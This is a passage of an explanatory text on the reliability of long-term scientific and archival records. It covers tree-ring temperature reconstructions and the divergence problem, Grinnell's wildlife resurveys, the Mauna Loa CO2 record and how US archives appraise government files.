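Fishers may take a risk by sharing what they know, since naming a good fishing ground could attract rivals or lead to restrictions. *Reconstructing the spatial and temporal dynamics of Ecuador’s artisanal small-scale fisheries* describes a project that fishing cooperatives requested and helped to design. The researchers explained their aims, asked for verbal consent and recorded no personal information. Of the 1,436 fishers they approached, 275 declined.

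Anonymity protects fishers, but it also prevents later researchers from checking a person's answers against a logbook. As a compromise, a cooperative could keep the list linking names to answers and decide who may use it. For Indigenous knowledge, one person's consent may not be enough. Thurstan notes that some Indigenous songs and other forms of cultural memory go back thousands of years, and a community may reasonably expect to decide what outsiders can record and publish.

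## When tree rings stopped tracking temperature

Some pines that grew in the Middle Ages survive as sunken trunks in the lakes of northern Finland and as dry deadwood in northern Sweden. Researchers use their rings to estimate how warm medieval summers were, but they have to assume that trees responded to warmth then as they do now. Thermometer records from the second half of the twentieth century show that this assumption was failing at many northern sites.

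### From wood to degrees

Near the cold limits of the forest, trees generally grow wider rings in warm summers, with denser wood at each ring's outer edge. Researchers therefore measure either ring width or maximum latewood density, the highest density of the wood formed late in the season. They average many trees from a site so that differences between individual trees mostly cancel out.

Researchers also have to remove the effect of age. A tree's rings get narrower as it grows, because it spreads its new wood around a thicker trunk. The older method fits a smooth curve to each tree's ring widths and keeps only the departures from it. If a tree lived from 1700 to 1900 while the climate slowly cooled, its rings narrowed because of both age and cooling, and the method removes both effects.

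Regional curve standardization avoids much of this problem. Researchers line up all the trees by age instead of by calendar year and work out the typical ring width at each age. If the typical width at age 50 is 1.0 mm and one tree's ring is 0.9 mm, that ring gets an index of 0.9. Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues (1998), in *Trees tell of past climates*, applied both methods to the same wood from the northern Urals, and regional curve standardization preserved far more of the slow changes over a thousand years. They add that no thermometer record is long enough to check changes from one century to the next.

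The next step is a regression, which fits a straight line between ring indices and thermometer readings:

temperature = a + b × ring index

Researchers choose the values of a and b that minimize the squared errors. In an invented example, the fit for 1901 to 1950 gives a = 7 and b = 5, so a normal ring, with an index of 1, corresponds to a summer temperature of 12 °C, which is also the average for those fifty years.

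A line usually fits the years used to draw it, so researchers test it on years they have withheld. The usual score is the reduction of error (RE):

RE = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the ring estimates) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the calibration average)

The table applies it to five withheld years, with temperatures in °C.

| Year | Ring index | Estimate | Thermometer | Squared error of estimate | Squared error of guessing 12 |
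|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Total | | | | 2.00 | 6.50 |

The RE is 1 − 2.00 / 6.50, or 0.69. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing 12 °C every year scores 0.

A stricter score, the coefficient of efficiency (CE), replaces the guess of 12 °C with the average of the withheld years, here 12.4 °C. In the example the CE is 0.65, close to the RE, but the two scores can differ greatly if the climate shifts. If all five summers had been 1.5 °C warmer and the rings had stayed the same, the CE would be −1.85. The RE would still be 0.32, because 12 °C would have become a very poor guess. A reconstruction can therefore miss a large warming and still get a positive RE.

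*Tree-Ring Based May-July Temperature Reconstruction Since AD 1630*, a study of the western Loess Plateau in China, reports an RE score of 0.46 and a CE score of 0.29 for a reconstruction calibrated on 1952 to 1981 and tested on 1982 to 2011. The trees grew less in warm years, presumably because heat dried the soil. Researchers can reconstruct temperature from a negative relation as well as a positive one, provided that the relation doesn't change.

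### What happened after 1950

In a second 1998 paper, *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree growth to temperature at high northern latitudes*, Briffa and colleagues reported that the relation had changed across much of the north. Their network had more than 300 sites, in the northern forests of America and Eurasia and on cool, moist mountains further south. Averaged over large regions, wood density followed summer temperature closely from the 1880s until about 1950 or 1960, then fell while summers warmed. This mismatch became known as the divergence problem.

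For decade-scale changes, the correlation between wood density and temperature was 0.89 from 1881 to 1960. Adding the 21 years through 1981 lowered it to 0.64, which reduced their shared variation from 79% to 41%. Yet the year-to-year correlation stayed at about 0.7. A warm summer still usually produced denser wood than the cool summer before it, so checking only year-to-year changes would not have revealed the problem.

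In some places, the year-to-year link between tree rings and temperature also weakened. In *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests*, D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues (2007) compared year-to-year changes in Alaskan tree rings and summer temperatures. The correlation fell from 0.62 for 1910–1969 to 0.31 for 1970–2002. They also found that three Northern Hemisphere reconstructions, based mainly on ring width, fell behind measured temperatures only after the mid-1980s. From 1970 to 1992, land outside the tropics warmed by 0.28 °C per decade, while the reconstructions that used regional curves rose by about 0.20 °C.

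### Possible causes

Drought stress is the explanation with the best local evidence. As Alaskan summers warmed, tree growth may have become limited by water rather than warmth. D'Arrigo and colleagues found that growth there had almost no positive correlation with summer rain in the early twentieth century, but a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 by the century's end. Growth declines were also more common at the warmer, drier Alaskan sites. At one site in Canada's Yukon, growth seemed to peak when July temperatures averaged 12.4 °C and to fall in hotter summers, which had become common since the 1960s.

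The Yukon result depends partly on which temperature record is used. Two climate centres had homogenized the readings from the nearest weather station, at Dawson, and the divergence at the site is considerably weaker with the version that shows much less warming. Drought is a less convincing explanation for the cool, moist sites that Briffa and colleagues studied. In the Siberian Arctic, other researchers instead blamed heavier winter snow, which melted later and delayed the start of growth.

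A loss of sunlight could have affected trees over a much wider area. Air pollution and changes in cloud cut the sunlight reaching the ground by an estimated 4 to 6% between 1961 and 1990. Far northern trees may be especially sensitive to this dimming because some have only about four weeks a year to grow. However, the dimming varied greatly from place to place, and satellite and ground measurements of it sometimes differ. Sunlight has also partly recovered since about 1990. If dimming were the main cause, tree rings should have begun to track temperature again where the skies cleared, which researchers could test.

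The case for ozone loss as a cause is weaker. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which can harm photosynthesis. Briffa and colleagues later compared satellite ozone data with the gap between wood density and temperature, and found marginally significant correlations in some northern regions. But the satellite data start in 1979, about two decades after the divergence began, so they can't show whether ozone loss started it.

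Some of the divergence may come from the way researchers remove the age trend. A curve fitted to a single tree has no later rings to constrain its recent end, so it can follow a real rise in growth, which is then removed along with the age trend. This end effect may be visible in one of the hemispheric reconstructions, which exists in two versions. The version made with individual curves shows hardly any warming after 1970. End effects therefore seem to make the divergence look worse, but they can't fully explain it, since the version made with regional curves also warms too slowly.

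Divergence can also depend on which temperature the rings are compared with. Trees grow mainly by day, while nights in some regions have warmed faster than days. In the southern Canadian Rockies, tree rings diverged from average summer temperatures but not from daytime maximum temperatures. D'Arrigo and colleagues concluded that the divergence probably had no single cause. That still seems right, because the timing differs between records and neighbouring trees sometimes responded in opposite ways.

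### Could it have happened before?

If the relation between tree growth and temperature failed after 1960, it may also have failed in earlier warm periods, when there were no thermometer readings to check it against. Suppose that rings stop widening once summers pass 13 °C. A medieval summer of 15 °C would then leave the same ring as one of 13 °C, and a reconstruction would make the Middle Ages look cooler than they were.

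Calibrating on the years of divergence causes the opposite error. In the example with five warmer summers, a line fitted to those years alone would assign a normal ring a temperature of 13.5 °C instead of 12 °C. Applied to medieval wood, it would make normal summers look 1.5 °C warmer than they were.

Many researchers avoid this second error by leaving recent decades out of the calibration. But this doesn't fix the first error, and it discards some of the warmest years on record, which are the best test of how trees respond to heat.

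One reply is that many sites do not diverge. Siberian pines at Sol Dav in Mongolia, for example, grew much faster as the climate warmed. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe a hemispheric reconstruction that Wilson and colleagues built from 15 series, each of which matched local temperatures. It still rose by only 0.18 °C per decade from 1970 to 2000, compared with 0.32 °C in the thermometer record, although the gap disappeared when Wilson and colleagues calibrated it against daytime maximum temperatures from May to August. But researchers chose these sites because they fitted recent temperatures, which doesn't guarantee that they fitted medieval ones.

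Comparing northern and southern trees is a better test because it can detect divergence in years without thermometer records. Edward Cook and colleagues compared eight northern sites with six further south, where divergence is weak or absent. The two groups tracked each other reasonably well for centuries, then separated after about 1950. D'Arrigo and colleagues take this as evidence that the divergence is recent and probably caused by people. The comparison matters most around the medieval warm period, but it is least certain there because few trees survive from that time.

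Researchers can also look for earlier divergence using other proxies, such as the corals that helped reveal the cold bias in sea temperature records. Reconstructions that combine many kinds of proxy broadly agree with those based on trees alone, but they usually include tree rings, so they are only a partly independent check.

### Measuring the cells

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from individual wood cells. For *Fennoscandian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate* (2023), Björklund, Seftigen and colleagues cut thin slices from 188 living and dead Scots pines in Sweden and Finland, photographed them under a microscope and measured about 50 million cells. For each ring, they took the difference between the thickest and thinnest cell walls. Some of the slices had been prepared differently by different laboratories, so the team used periods of overlap to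 put the measurements on the same scale.

Cell-wall measurements explain about 77% of the variation in regional summer temperature since 1850, compared with 63% for the older X-ray density measurements. Since 1960, the figures are 74% and 57%. The cell-wall measurements follow recent warming closely, and removing the age trend hardly changes the result, so end effects can't have produced it.

Weather damage in 1902 and 1903 helps explain why the older X-ray method did worse. Heavy snow and a sudden freeze broke many pine branches, and icy winds the next spring stunted the new shoots. The damaged trees formed extremely narrow rings for up to six years. Their cell walls still reflected summer temperature, but the X-ray measurements were too low, probably because X-rays cannot resolve such narrow rings. At least some of the trouble with density records may therefore come from the measurements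 rather than the trees.

The two methods give very different baselines. According to the X-ray data, the period from 850 to 1100 was exceptionally warm and the past century only somewhat warmer than average. The cell data show a moderately warm medieval period and a much warmer present. Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that better measurement alone does not easily explain such a large gap. They point out that climate models match the cell data. This is weaker support than the match with thermometers, because scientists also want to use such reconstructions to test the models.

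The result covers one region, and the team says only that the method "could possibly" reduce divergence elsewhere. The team reports the same finding for Yamal in Siberia in a conference abstract, *Fennoscandian AND Yamalian tree-ring anatomy shows a warmer modern than medieval climate* (2024). The northern sites with the strongest divergence would be the best places to try the method next.

### The 1999 cover graph

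The divergence problem became a public controversy because of a graph on the cover of a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report. The graph showed temperatures reconstructed from proxies, including Briffa's tree-ring series. In November 2009, somebody published about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia without permission. In one, quoted by Skeptical Science, the climatologist Phil Jones wrote that he had added real temperatures to each series from 1981, and to Briffa's from 1961, "to hide the decline".

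The decline was in the tree-ring series, which had fallen while thermometers showed warming. Many critics mistook it for a decline in global temperature. Jones had cut off the tree-ring series and continued the line with thermometer readings.

The university commissioned an inquiry under Sir Muir Russell. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) concluded that the scientists' honesty and rigour were not in doubt, but that they had consistently failed to be open enough. They called the graph misleading and said that scientists may cut a series short or join it to another only if they say so clearly in the caption or text. They rejected the charge that researchers had hidden divergence in general, since the unit's own papers discussed it openly. Jones co-authored both of the 1998 papers.

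Panel member Geoffrey Boulton told reporters that nobody had intended to mislead. According to The Independent, he said the document explained the true position elsewhere, but that the caption should have too. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, objected to the review calling the graph an icon, because it had been obscure until the emails came out.

Both points are fair, but neither makes the graph acceptable. Someone deciding how far to trust a proxy needs to know how well it matches thermometers in the years when both exist. The graph replaced the proxy data from the years of worst disagreement with thermometer readings, so the match looked perfect.

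### Fifteen groups, one set of rings

Even when researchers are open about their methods, their choices can change the result. In *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions* (2021), Büntgen, Allen and colleagues tested how much by giving 15 research groups the same ring widths from nine regions. Each group independently reconstructed Northern Hemisphere summer temperatures over the past 2,000 years.

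No two groups worked the same way. Nine used every ring series, while others dropped short or duplicate ones. Nine used all nine regions, five used seven, and one used only five. They also removed the age trend by different methods and calibrated against different thermometer datasets. Most calibrated against June to August temperatures, but some used periods of two, four or five months.

The 15 reconstructions are similar in broad outline. All show cooling after large volcanic eruptions, and in nine, the warmest summer of the whole period falls between 1994 and 2016. They differ much more in the size of temperature changes. Estimates for the summer of 536, which eight groups found to be the coldest, range from 0.4 to 3.4 °C below the 1961–1990 average.

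The size of this disagreement depends partly on which years researchers use to align the curves. If they use 1961–1990, the curves agree best in modern times and spread apart in the sixth century. Using the cold years from 536 to 565 instead improves the agreement in that period but makes the curves spread apart in the twentieth century.

Divergence also varied with the method. Three reconstructions were about 0.4 °C too cold in the 1990s, while three others followed the warming very well. One of the latter included thermometer readings, much like the 1999 graph, but Büntgen and colleagues disclose this. The groups that made this reconstruction and one of the other two that matched well also fitted a separate curve to each tree, which probably removed some of the slow changes in earlier centuries. A good match with recent temperatures is therefore a poor reason by itself to trust a reconstruction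 of the distant past.

Büntgen and colleagues recommend using the average of all 15 reconstructions as the best estimate and their range as a measure of the uncertainty from researchers' choices. The average scores well on withheld years, with an RE of 0.44 to 0.74 and a CE of 0.23 to 0.45. But the range leaves out any error in the rings, which all 15 groups would share.

Methodological choices still affect newer reconstructions. *Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE* allowed for the different altitudes at which the timber in old Swiss buildings had grown, and used improved methods to remove the effects of insect outbreaks. It found smaller long-term changes than earlier reconstructions had. Anyone can download the ring widths from the 15-group experiment, but the code isn't archived, so a reader who wants to know exactly why two of the curves differ may have to ask the groups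 that made them.

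## Surveys designed to be repeated: Grinnell's field notes and the Keeling curve

Schooner captains kept logs to earn a bounty, and naval officers did so because the Admiralty required it. Joseph Grinnell, the first director of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, kept records for biologists who would work long after his death. In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air with methods meant to keep readings comparable over many years. Both men left later researchers with far less guesswork than those who had to infer which fleets used canvas buckets.

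### What Grinnell's teams recorded

Grinnell thought that California's booming population threatened its wildlife, so his museum set out to document the state's mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. NSC Alliance (2016), an association of natural history collections, counts nearly 108,000 specimens, 9,070 photographs and some 20,000 pages of field notes from his 31 years as director. He wrote in 1910 that the museum's greatest value would appear only after "the lapse of many years, possibly a century", and only if somebody kept the material safe.

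Each page of the field notes has the collector's name, the place, the date and a page number at the top, so a reader can tell where a loose sheet belongs. Grinnell also recorded much that no survey needed. On page 2454, from San Diego, Grinnell (1925) describes an ageing acquaintance's forgetfulness and a lunch with a banker at the University Club.

Grinnell's teams described and mapped their routes, photographed the sites and marked them on topographic maps. They listed the bird species they saw each day and, where they trapped small mammals, noted their trapping effort and what they caught. *Concordant and opposing effects of climate and land-use change on avian assemblages*, a study based on their notebooks, reports that the notes let modern teams identify the old survey locations very accurately.

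The specimens provide a further check. A name in a notebook may be wrong, and biologists have since split some species into two, but they can re-examine the preserved skin and skull to see which species the animal was.

### How much a blank night proves

An empty trap can mean that a species is absent, or that it is present but wasn't caught. Detectability is the chance that a survey records a species that is present. If trappers catch a mouse species on 30% of the nights they spend where it lives, their chance of catching it at least once in four nights is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. They will miss it at about one occupied site in four.

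One visit without a capture therefore doesn't prove that the mouse is absent. If the trappers started with a 50% chance that it was present, four nights without a capture lower that chance to 0.24 / (0.24 + 1), or about 19%.

Comparing two surveys is even harder, because a later team may use better traps. The table shows an invented example with 100 sites and four nights of trapping at each.

| | First survey | Second survey |
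|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catch per night | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a catch in four nights | 76% | 97% |
| Sites where the mouse lives | 50 | 39 |
| Sites where trappers find it | 38 | 38 |

The mouse has disappeared from 22% of its original 50 sites, but both teams find it at 38. If it had stayed at all 50, the second team would have found it at about 49 and might have reported that it was spreading.

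Biologists correct for this with an occupancy model. *Have bird distributions shifted along an elevational gradient on a tropical mountain?* describes its two levels: the probability that a site is occupied (ψ), and the probability of detecting the species if it is (*p*). For a site where trappers caught the mouse only on the second of four nights, the probability of that record is:

ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × (1 − p)

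A site with four blank nights has two possible explanations, so the model adds them together:

ψ × (1 − p)⁴ + (1 − ψ)

The first term covers an occupied site where the trappers failed to catch the species, and the second covers an unoccupied site. Researchers choose the values of ψ and *p* that make the full set of records most probable.

Repeat catches make it possible to distinguish rarity from poor trapping in the model. At sites where trappers find the mouse at all, they will catch it on an average of 1.6 nights out of four if *p* is 0.3, and on 2.5 nights if *p* is 0.6. This information comes from the night-by-night record. If Grinnell's teams had left only a list of the species found at each site, nobody could have estimated how much they had missed.

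The model usually assumes that the nights are independent, which is false if mice learn to like the bait or avoid the traps. It also assumes that no mouse moves in or out during the visit.

### Yosemite after ninety years

Grinnell's teams surveyed Yosemite National Park and the land on either side of it between 1914 and 1920. Biologists from his museum resurveyed the area from 2003 to 2006. In *Impact of a century of climate change on small-mammal communities*, Moritz, Patton and colleagues (2008) compared the two surveys over a 3,000-metre range of elevation, using occupancy models to allow for differences in detectability. Half of the 28 species they monitored had shifted their elevation limits substantially upwards, by about 500 metres on average.

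Species from low elevations tended to spread uphill, while species from high elevations lost the lower part of their range. Farms and suburbs are an unlikely cause, because the park has protected most of this land. The team considers the shifts consistent with a rise of about 3 °C in minimum temperatures. A rough check supports this. Air typically cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of elevation, so an animal would have to climb about 460 metres to escape 3 °C of warming. But the other half of the species did not shift this way, so temperature alone does not reliably predict how any one species will respond.

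How confidently a survey can conclude that a species has left its lowest sites depends on *p*, the chance of detecting it there on a given night. If *p* is 0.3 and trappers catch none in four nights at each of three sites, the chance that they missed a species present at all three is 0.24³, or 1.4%. But animals are often scarce near the edge of their range, and if *p* is only 0.1 there, that chance rises to 28%. A team that applied one detection rate to the whole mountain could easily mistake a decline in numbers for disappearance.

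The researchers "didn't set out to study the effects of climate change", according to *Warming in Yosemite National Park sends small mammals packing* (2008). They wanted to see what had changed. Grinnell had been worried about settlers rather than the climate, but the researchers could still use his notes to study the effects of warming because he had recorded places, dates and effort as well as conclusions.

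### A different result for birds

*Estimating the Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Species Richness* summarises a resurvey by Morgan Tingley and Steven Beissinger of 77 sites in the Sierra Nevada that Grinnell's teams had visited. After allowing for detectability, they found fewer bird species than before at all elevations. An uphill shift alone can't explain this, because the higher sites should then have gained species from below.

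They also found species turnover of 20 to 49% at individual sites, with a median of 35%. Turnover measures how much the list of species has changed, and it can be large even when the total number hardly changes. For example, a site with 40 species that loses eight and gains six still has 38.

The same paper's analysis of a database of casual sightings in Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks gives a slightly different result. It suggests that the number of bird species below 3,000 metres has fallen since 1980, while the number above that height may have risen. The fall is fairly believable because people reported more sightings over the period, which should have raised the species count. The evidence for a rise is weaker because nobody recorded how much time observers spent on the peaks. The two studies also cover different years, so they don't necessarily conflict.

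Changes since Grinnell's surveys also vary by region. *Concordant and opposing effects* reports a resurvey of 71 of his bird sites, 43 in California's Central Valley and its foothills and 28 around Los Angeles. The Los Angeles sites had lost many species, while the number in the Central Valley had stayed about the same despite a century of intensive farming. Resurveying only one region would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

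A resurvey also needs a method that can still detect and identify the same species. The researchers on the tropical mountain used sound recordings for their modern survey and detected 33 species, down from 37 in the earlier survey, but they could compare only 21 between the two. They mostly left out hummingbirds because they had trouble telling the species apart by ear, and they left out the red-tailed hawk because many of its calls came from birds flying over. An occupancy model can correct for a species that has become harder to detect, but not for one that the new method cannot identify.

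### Choosing the air

In the 1950s, scientists did not know clearly how much CO2 the atmosphere contained. *Counting his years in CO2* (Viste, 2026) explains that measurements varied with place and time, and that readings affected by local disturbances could not represent the whole globe. Keeling's solution was to measure continuously at a few remote sites, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa*.

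One of these was a new weather observatory 3,394 metres up Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. It is far from cities and surrounded by thousands of kilometres of ocean, so the air that reaches it has usually had time to mix. Keeling, who worked at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, installed equipment there in 1957, and the record begins in March 1958.

Even on a remote volcano, local conditions affect CO2 measurements. Plants lower on the island take in CO2 during the day, and the volcano's crater releases it. The observatory therefore accepts only hours with "background" conditions. According to *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), automated systems remove spikes from the crater, and further checks remove the daily effect of vegetation. The accepted hours are averaged by day, and the daily averages by month.

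Throwing away awkward readings can make a curve suspiciously smooth, but that worry seems minor here. The filter removes disturbances that last for hours, while the rise has lasted for decades and also appears at stations in other parts of the world. The problem would be more serious if the operators changed the rules from year to year or deleted the data from the rejected hours, because nobody could then test what the filter had done.

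### Reference gases

Keeling's original instrument was an infrared gas analyser. CO2 absorbs infrared light, so the more CO2 an air sample contains, the less light gets through. The instrument's reading is only a signal, which drifts as parts age or the room warms up.

Operators correct for drift by regularly feeding the analyser reference gases, which are cylinders of air with a known amount of CO2. In an invented example, a cylinder with 400 parts per million (ppm) gives a signal of 50 units and one with 440 ppm gives 58, so each unit is worth 5 ppm. Outside air gives 55.8 units, which is 5.8 above the first cylinder, so it contains 400 + 5 × 5.8, or 429 ppm. A month later the instrument has drifted, and every signal is one unit higher. The cylinders now give 51 and 59 and the air gives 56.8, but the difference is still 5.8, so the calculated concentration is still 429 ppm.

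This works only if the labels on the cylinders are right. If both cylinders contain 1 ppm more than labelled, every result will be 1 ppm too low, and nobody could detect the error from the readings alone. Laboratories therefore check the cylinders in use against a more carefully kept set. They check that set by extracting the CO2 from a known quantity of air and measuring the pressure, volume and temperature of the CO2.

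An error of 1 ppm mattered because CO2 was rising by less than 1 ppm a year in the 1960s. A standard that drifted by half a ppm a year could have hidden more than half of the rise. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (2009), a chapter on the lessons of the Scripps programme, presents the programme's history partly as an effort to limit systematic error, which taking more readings does not reduce.

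The reference gases also let the operators replace the instrument without starting a new record. In 2019 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the observatory, switched to a laser analyser. The old and new readings are comparable because both are calibrated to the same scale. Ships' thermometers had no such common reference, so comparing fleets could show how much their readings differed but not which were accurate.

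### Two programmes on one mountain

NOAA has measured CO2 on Mauna Loa since May 1974, in parallel with Scripps. The two programmes use separate instruments and different sampling procedures, and Scripps keeps its own calibration scale. If the two series drifted apart, both teams would know that something was wrong, and they could start by checking the reference gases to find out which series was at fault.

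This permanent overlap protects well against a faulty instrument but less well against problems on the mountain, as three interruptions show.

In 1964, budget cuts required by Congress stopped the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's measurements at Mauna Loa for several months. NOAA had not yet begun its own series, so nobody else was measuring there. Scripps says the programme would have ended then without Keeling. In 1984 an eruption cut off the power, and Scripps has no readings from 26 March to 29 April. It reports that a generator then allowed measurements to resume.

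In late November 2022, lava from another eruption cut the power line and the road. This interrupted both programmes' measurements, because their separate instruments were at the same site. NOAA used a temporary site on Maunakea, a volcano about 34 kilometres to the north, from December until measurements on Mauna Loa resumed in July 2023.

None of these gaps does much harm to the long-term curve. CO2 follows a regular seasonal cycle, so researchers can estimate a missing month from the months around it and from the same month in other years. Losing the reference scale would be far worse. If the programme had restarted in 1964 with new reference gases that nobody had compared with the old ones, researchers could not have told whether a step in the curve came from a change in the air or from the change of cylinders.

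### Who pays for the curve in 2026

Both programmes were still operating in 2026. NOAA's *Trends in CO2* gives an average of 429.12 ppm for July 2026, up from 427.87 a year earlier. In 1958 the level was about 315 ppm.

Their funding is less secure than the curve's fame might suggest. Charles Keeling's son Ralph, who now runs the Scripps programme, once received about $700,000 a year for it from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reports that the foundation then stopped paying, and that he cut staff to keep going on about $350,000. Monroe writes on the project's website, *The Keeling Curve*, that Schmidt Sciences, a private philanthropic organisation, is now the main funder of the Scripps measurements on Mauna Loa, and that Earth Networks, a technology company, also contributes.

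NOAA's share depends on Congress. The Trump administration's 2026 budget request would have closed the agency's research office, which monitors greenhouse gases. Ralph Keeling (2025), in *Donald Trump's war on climate science has staggering implications*, protested that the plan listed the Mauna Loa Observatory among the programmes to be cut. Congress refused to close the office. The spending bill gave it $634 million, against a request of zero, according to Freedman (2026) in *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research*. KGOU's *Federal funding law includes money for Oklahoma weather, climate institutions* (2026) reports that the president signed the bill in January.

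The administration's budget request for 2027 again proposed cutting the Mauna Loa observatory. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft bill that keeps the research office and holds its funding roughly level (Gerard 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). The draft still had to pass both chambers and be signed by the president, and funding the office would not guarantee funding for the observatory.

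If NOAA closed the site, the Scripps series would be at risk too, even with its private funding, because its instruments depend on NOAA's observatory. Scientists would still know how much CO2 was in the air, because Scripps manages 14 sampling stations and NOAA has its own global network. But the longest direct record would stop, and anyone who wanted to continue it from another mountain would first need to run both sites at the same time.

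Long records are hard to fund partly because they look the same every year. Revkin, in *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World*, quotes the physicist Will Happer, who thinks extra CO2 is good but supports measuring it. Happer said when scientists ask Congress for money to continue such records, the response is "Aren't you finished yet?"

### What each design misses

Grinnell's survey was cheap to maintain because, between the 1920s and 2003, the museum had to keep the notebooks and specimens safe but did not have to send anyone back to Yosemite. However, two surveys give only two points in time. If a mouse's lower limit was at 1,000 metres in 1915 and 1,500 metres in 2005, the limit may have risen steadily, jumped in the 1980s, or gone higher and come partway back down. Numbers of small mammals also vary a lot from year to year, so a few unusual years in either survey could be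 mistaken for a trend. Spreading each survey over several years reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Scripps has considered what the CO2 record would look like if teams had taken measurements only every decade or two. People would have asked whether the later points were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation. The seasons alone could have misled the teams. On Mauna Loa, CO2 is about 6 ppm lower in September than in May. If the underlying level had risen by 4 ppm between a measurement in May and one in September a few years later, the team would have reported a fall of 2 ppm.

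Continuous measurement can also catch changes that a survey repeated after a century would find too late for people to act on. Revkin describes how air monitoring pointed to new emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical that destroys ozone, and led to the discovery that companies in China were breaking the ban.

However, a continuous record covers only what its designers chose to measure. The Mauna Loa analyser recorded one gas at one place, and the air that passed through it cannot be tested again. Grinnell's teams collected whole animals, so later biologists can test the skins for things he could not measure. Even so, his notes are a better guide to where a species lived than to how abundant it was, and they may omit animals that his teams' traps could not catch.

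The early measurements at Mauna Loa did not include oxygen, which would have helped scientists work out where the CO2 people released was going. Scientists can estimate how much CO2 people have released and measure how much remains in the air, but CO2 readings alone cannot show how much of the rest went into the sea and how much into plants. Oxygen helps to separate the two, because growing plants release it while seawater that absorbs CO2 does not. Ralph Keeling later started an oxygen record, but it does not go back to 1958, when the CO2 record began.

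## How archives decide which government records survive

Grinnell's museum kept his notebooks because preserving them was part of its job. Government offices write records to do their work, and they produce far more than any archive could store. By the mid-1970s, US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) headquarters was filling about one filing cabinet a day. Somebody has to decide which records to keep permanently, and archivists call this decision appraisal.

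Archives keep only a very small share of government records. The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) classed about 20% of the bureau's records as permanent, and put this at six or seven times the share for other federal agencies. The share for those agencies was therefore about 3%.

### From a shelf of files to a rule

The service is now the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), whose *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) describes how a group of records gets its retention schedule. For example, a benefits office might have thousands of files on refused claims and no schedule for them.

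The office starts with an inventory that groups records into series, such as all the files that result from deciding claims, rather than listing every folder. The guide advises records officers to ask staff what they do rather than what records they hold, because many don't realise that the information they use is a record.

Next, the office describes the series and proposes what should happen to it, for example "destroy seven years after the claim closes". The retention period has to cover the office's own needs, audits and the time limit for lawsuits, but privacy law may require earlier deletion.

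A NARA appraiser then checks whether the files have lasting value, and may ask to see examples. If the office wants to destroy records that had no schedule before, or to destroy records sooner than an earlier schedule allowed, NARA must publish a notice and give the public 45 days to comment. The head of NARA, the Archivist of the United States, makes the final decision. A simple schedule usually takes up to six months, and a complicated one can take more than a year.

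From then on, the office follows the schedule without asking permission for each batch. It destroys temporary records when their retention period ends and transfers permanent ones to NARA, usually after 15 to 30 years.

A schedule normally covers files that don't exist yet. If the benefits office later changes how it decides claims, the old rule still applies until somebody revises it, even if the new files contain evidence the appraiser never considered. NARA permanently keeps its own file on each appraisal, so a later reader can at least find out why a series was destroyed.

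### Who should choose, and on what grounds

In a manual published in 1922, the British archivist Hilary Jenkinson argued that archivists should not select which records to keep. He thought records were good evidence because the people who wrote them were doing their jobs, not addressing historians. If archivists keep what interests them, later readers cannot tell whether many records on a subject survive because the office spent its time on it or because an archivist favored it. Jenkinson therefore wanted the officials who made the records to decide what to destroy, based only on what their work required.

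The cod schooners' logs, which nobody wrote for fisheries scientists, support part of Jenkinson's case. But his rule also works only if officials don't mind how they will look to posterity.

The American archivist T. R. Schellenberg argued that archivists must choose which records to keep because modern governments produce too many to keep them all. In a 1956 bulletin, he distinguished a record's primary value, to the office that made it, from its secondary value, to everyone else. Secondary value can be evidential, meaning that the record documents how the office was organised and what it did, or informational, meaning that it tells us about people, places or events. An FBI file on the leader of a radical group might have evidential value for what it shows about how agents used wiretaps, and informational value for what it shows about the group's internal politics. The main advantage of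 these categories is that archivists have to give a reason for each choice, which other people can dispute.

In macro-appraisal, which the archivist Terry Cook and others developed at Canada's national archives from about 1990, archivists first study what a department does, which of its functions affect citizens most and which offices carry them out. They then look for the records that best document those functions. This is practical because a department may have millions of files but only a few hundred functions. It can also favour ordinary case files if deciding claims is the department's most important contact with the public. But archivists learn about functions largely from laws, organisation charts and interviews, which may leave out what staff do informally or illegally.

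### The FBI files case

FBI agents worked from field offices around the country and reported to headquarters in Washington. In 1945 and 1946 the National Archives allowed the bureau to destroy old field office files, on the understanding that headquarters held the same information in full or in summary. Before agreeing, archivists looked at a few files that the bureau had picked. By 1977, field offices could destroy criminal files five years after a case closed.

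Steinwall (1986), in *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case*, reports that archivists did not examine the FBI's files again until 1978. J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director until 1972, did not let outsiders see them, so the archivists relied on the bureau's descriptions.

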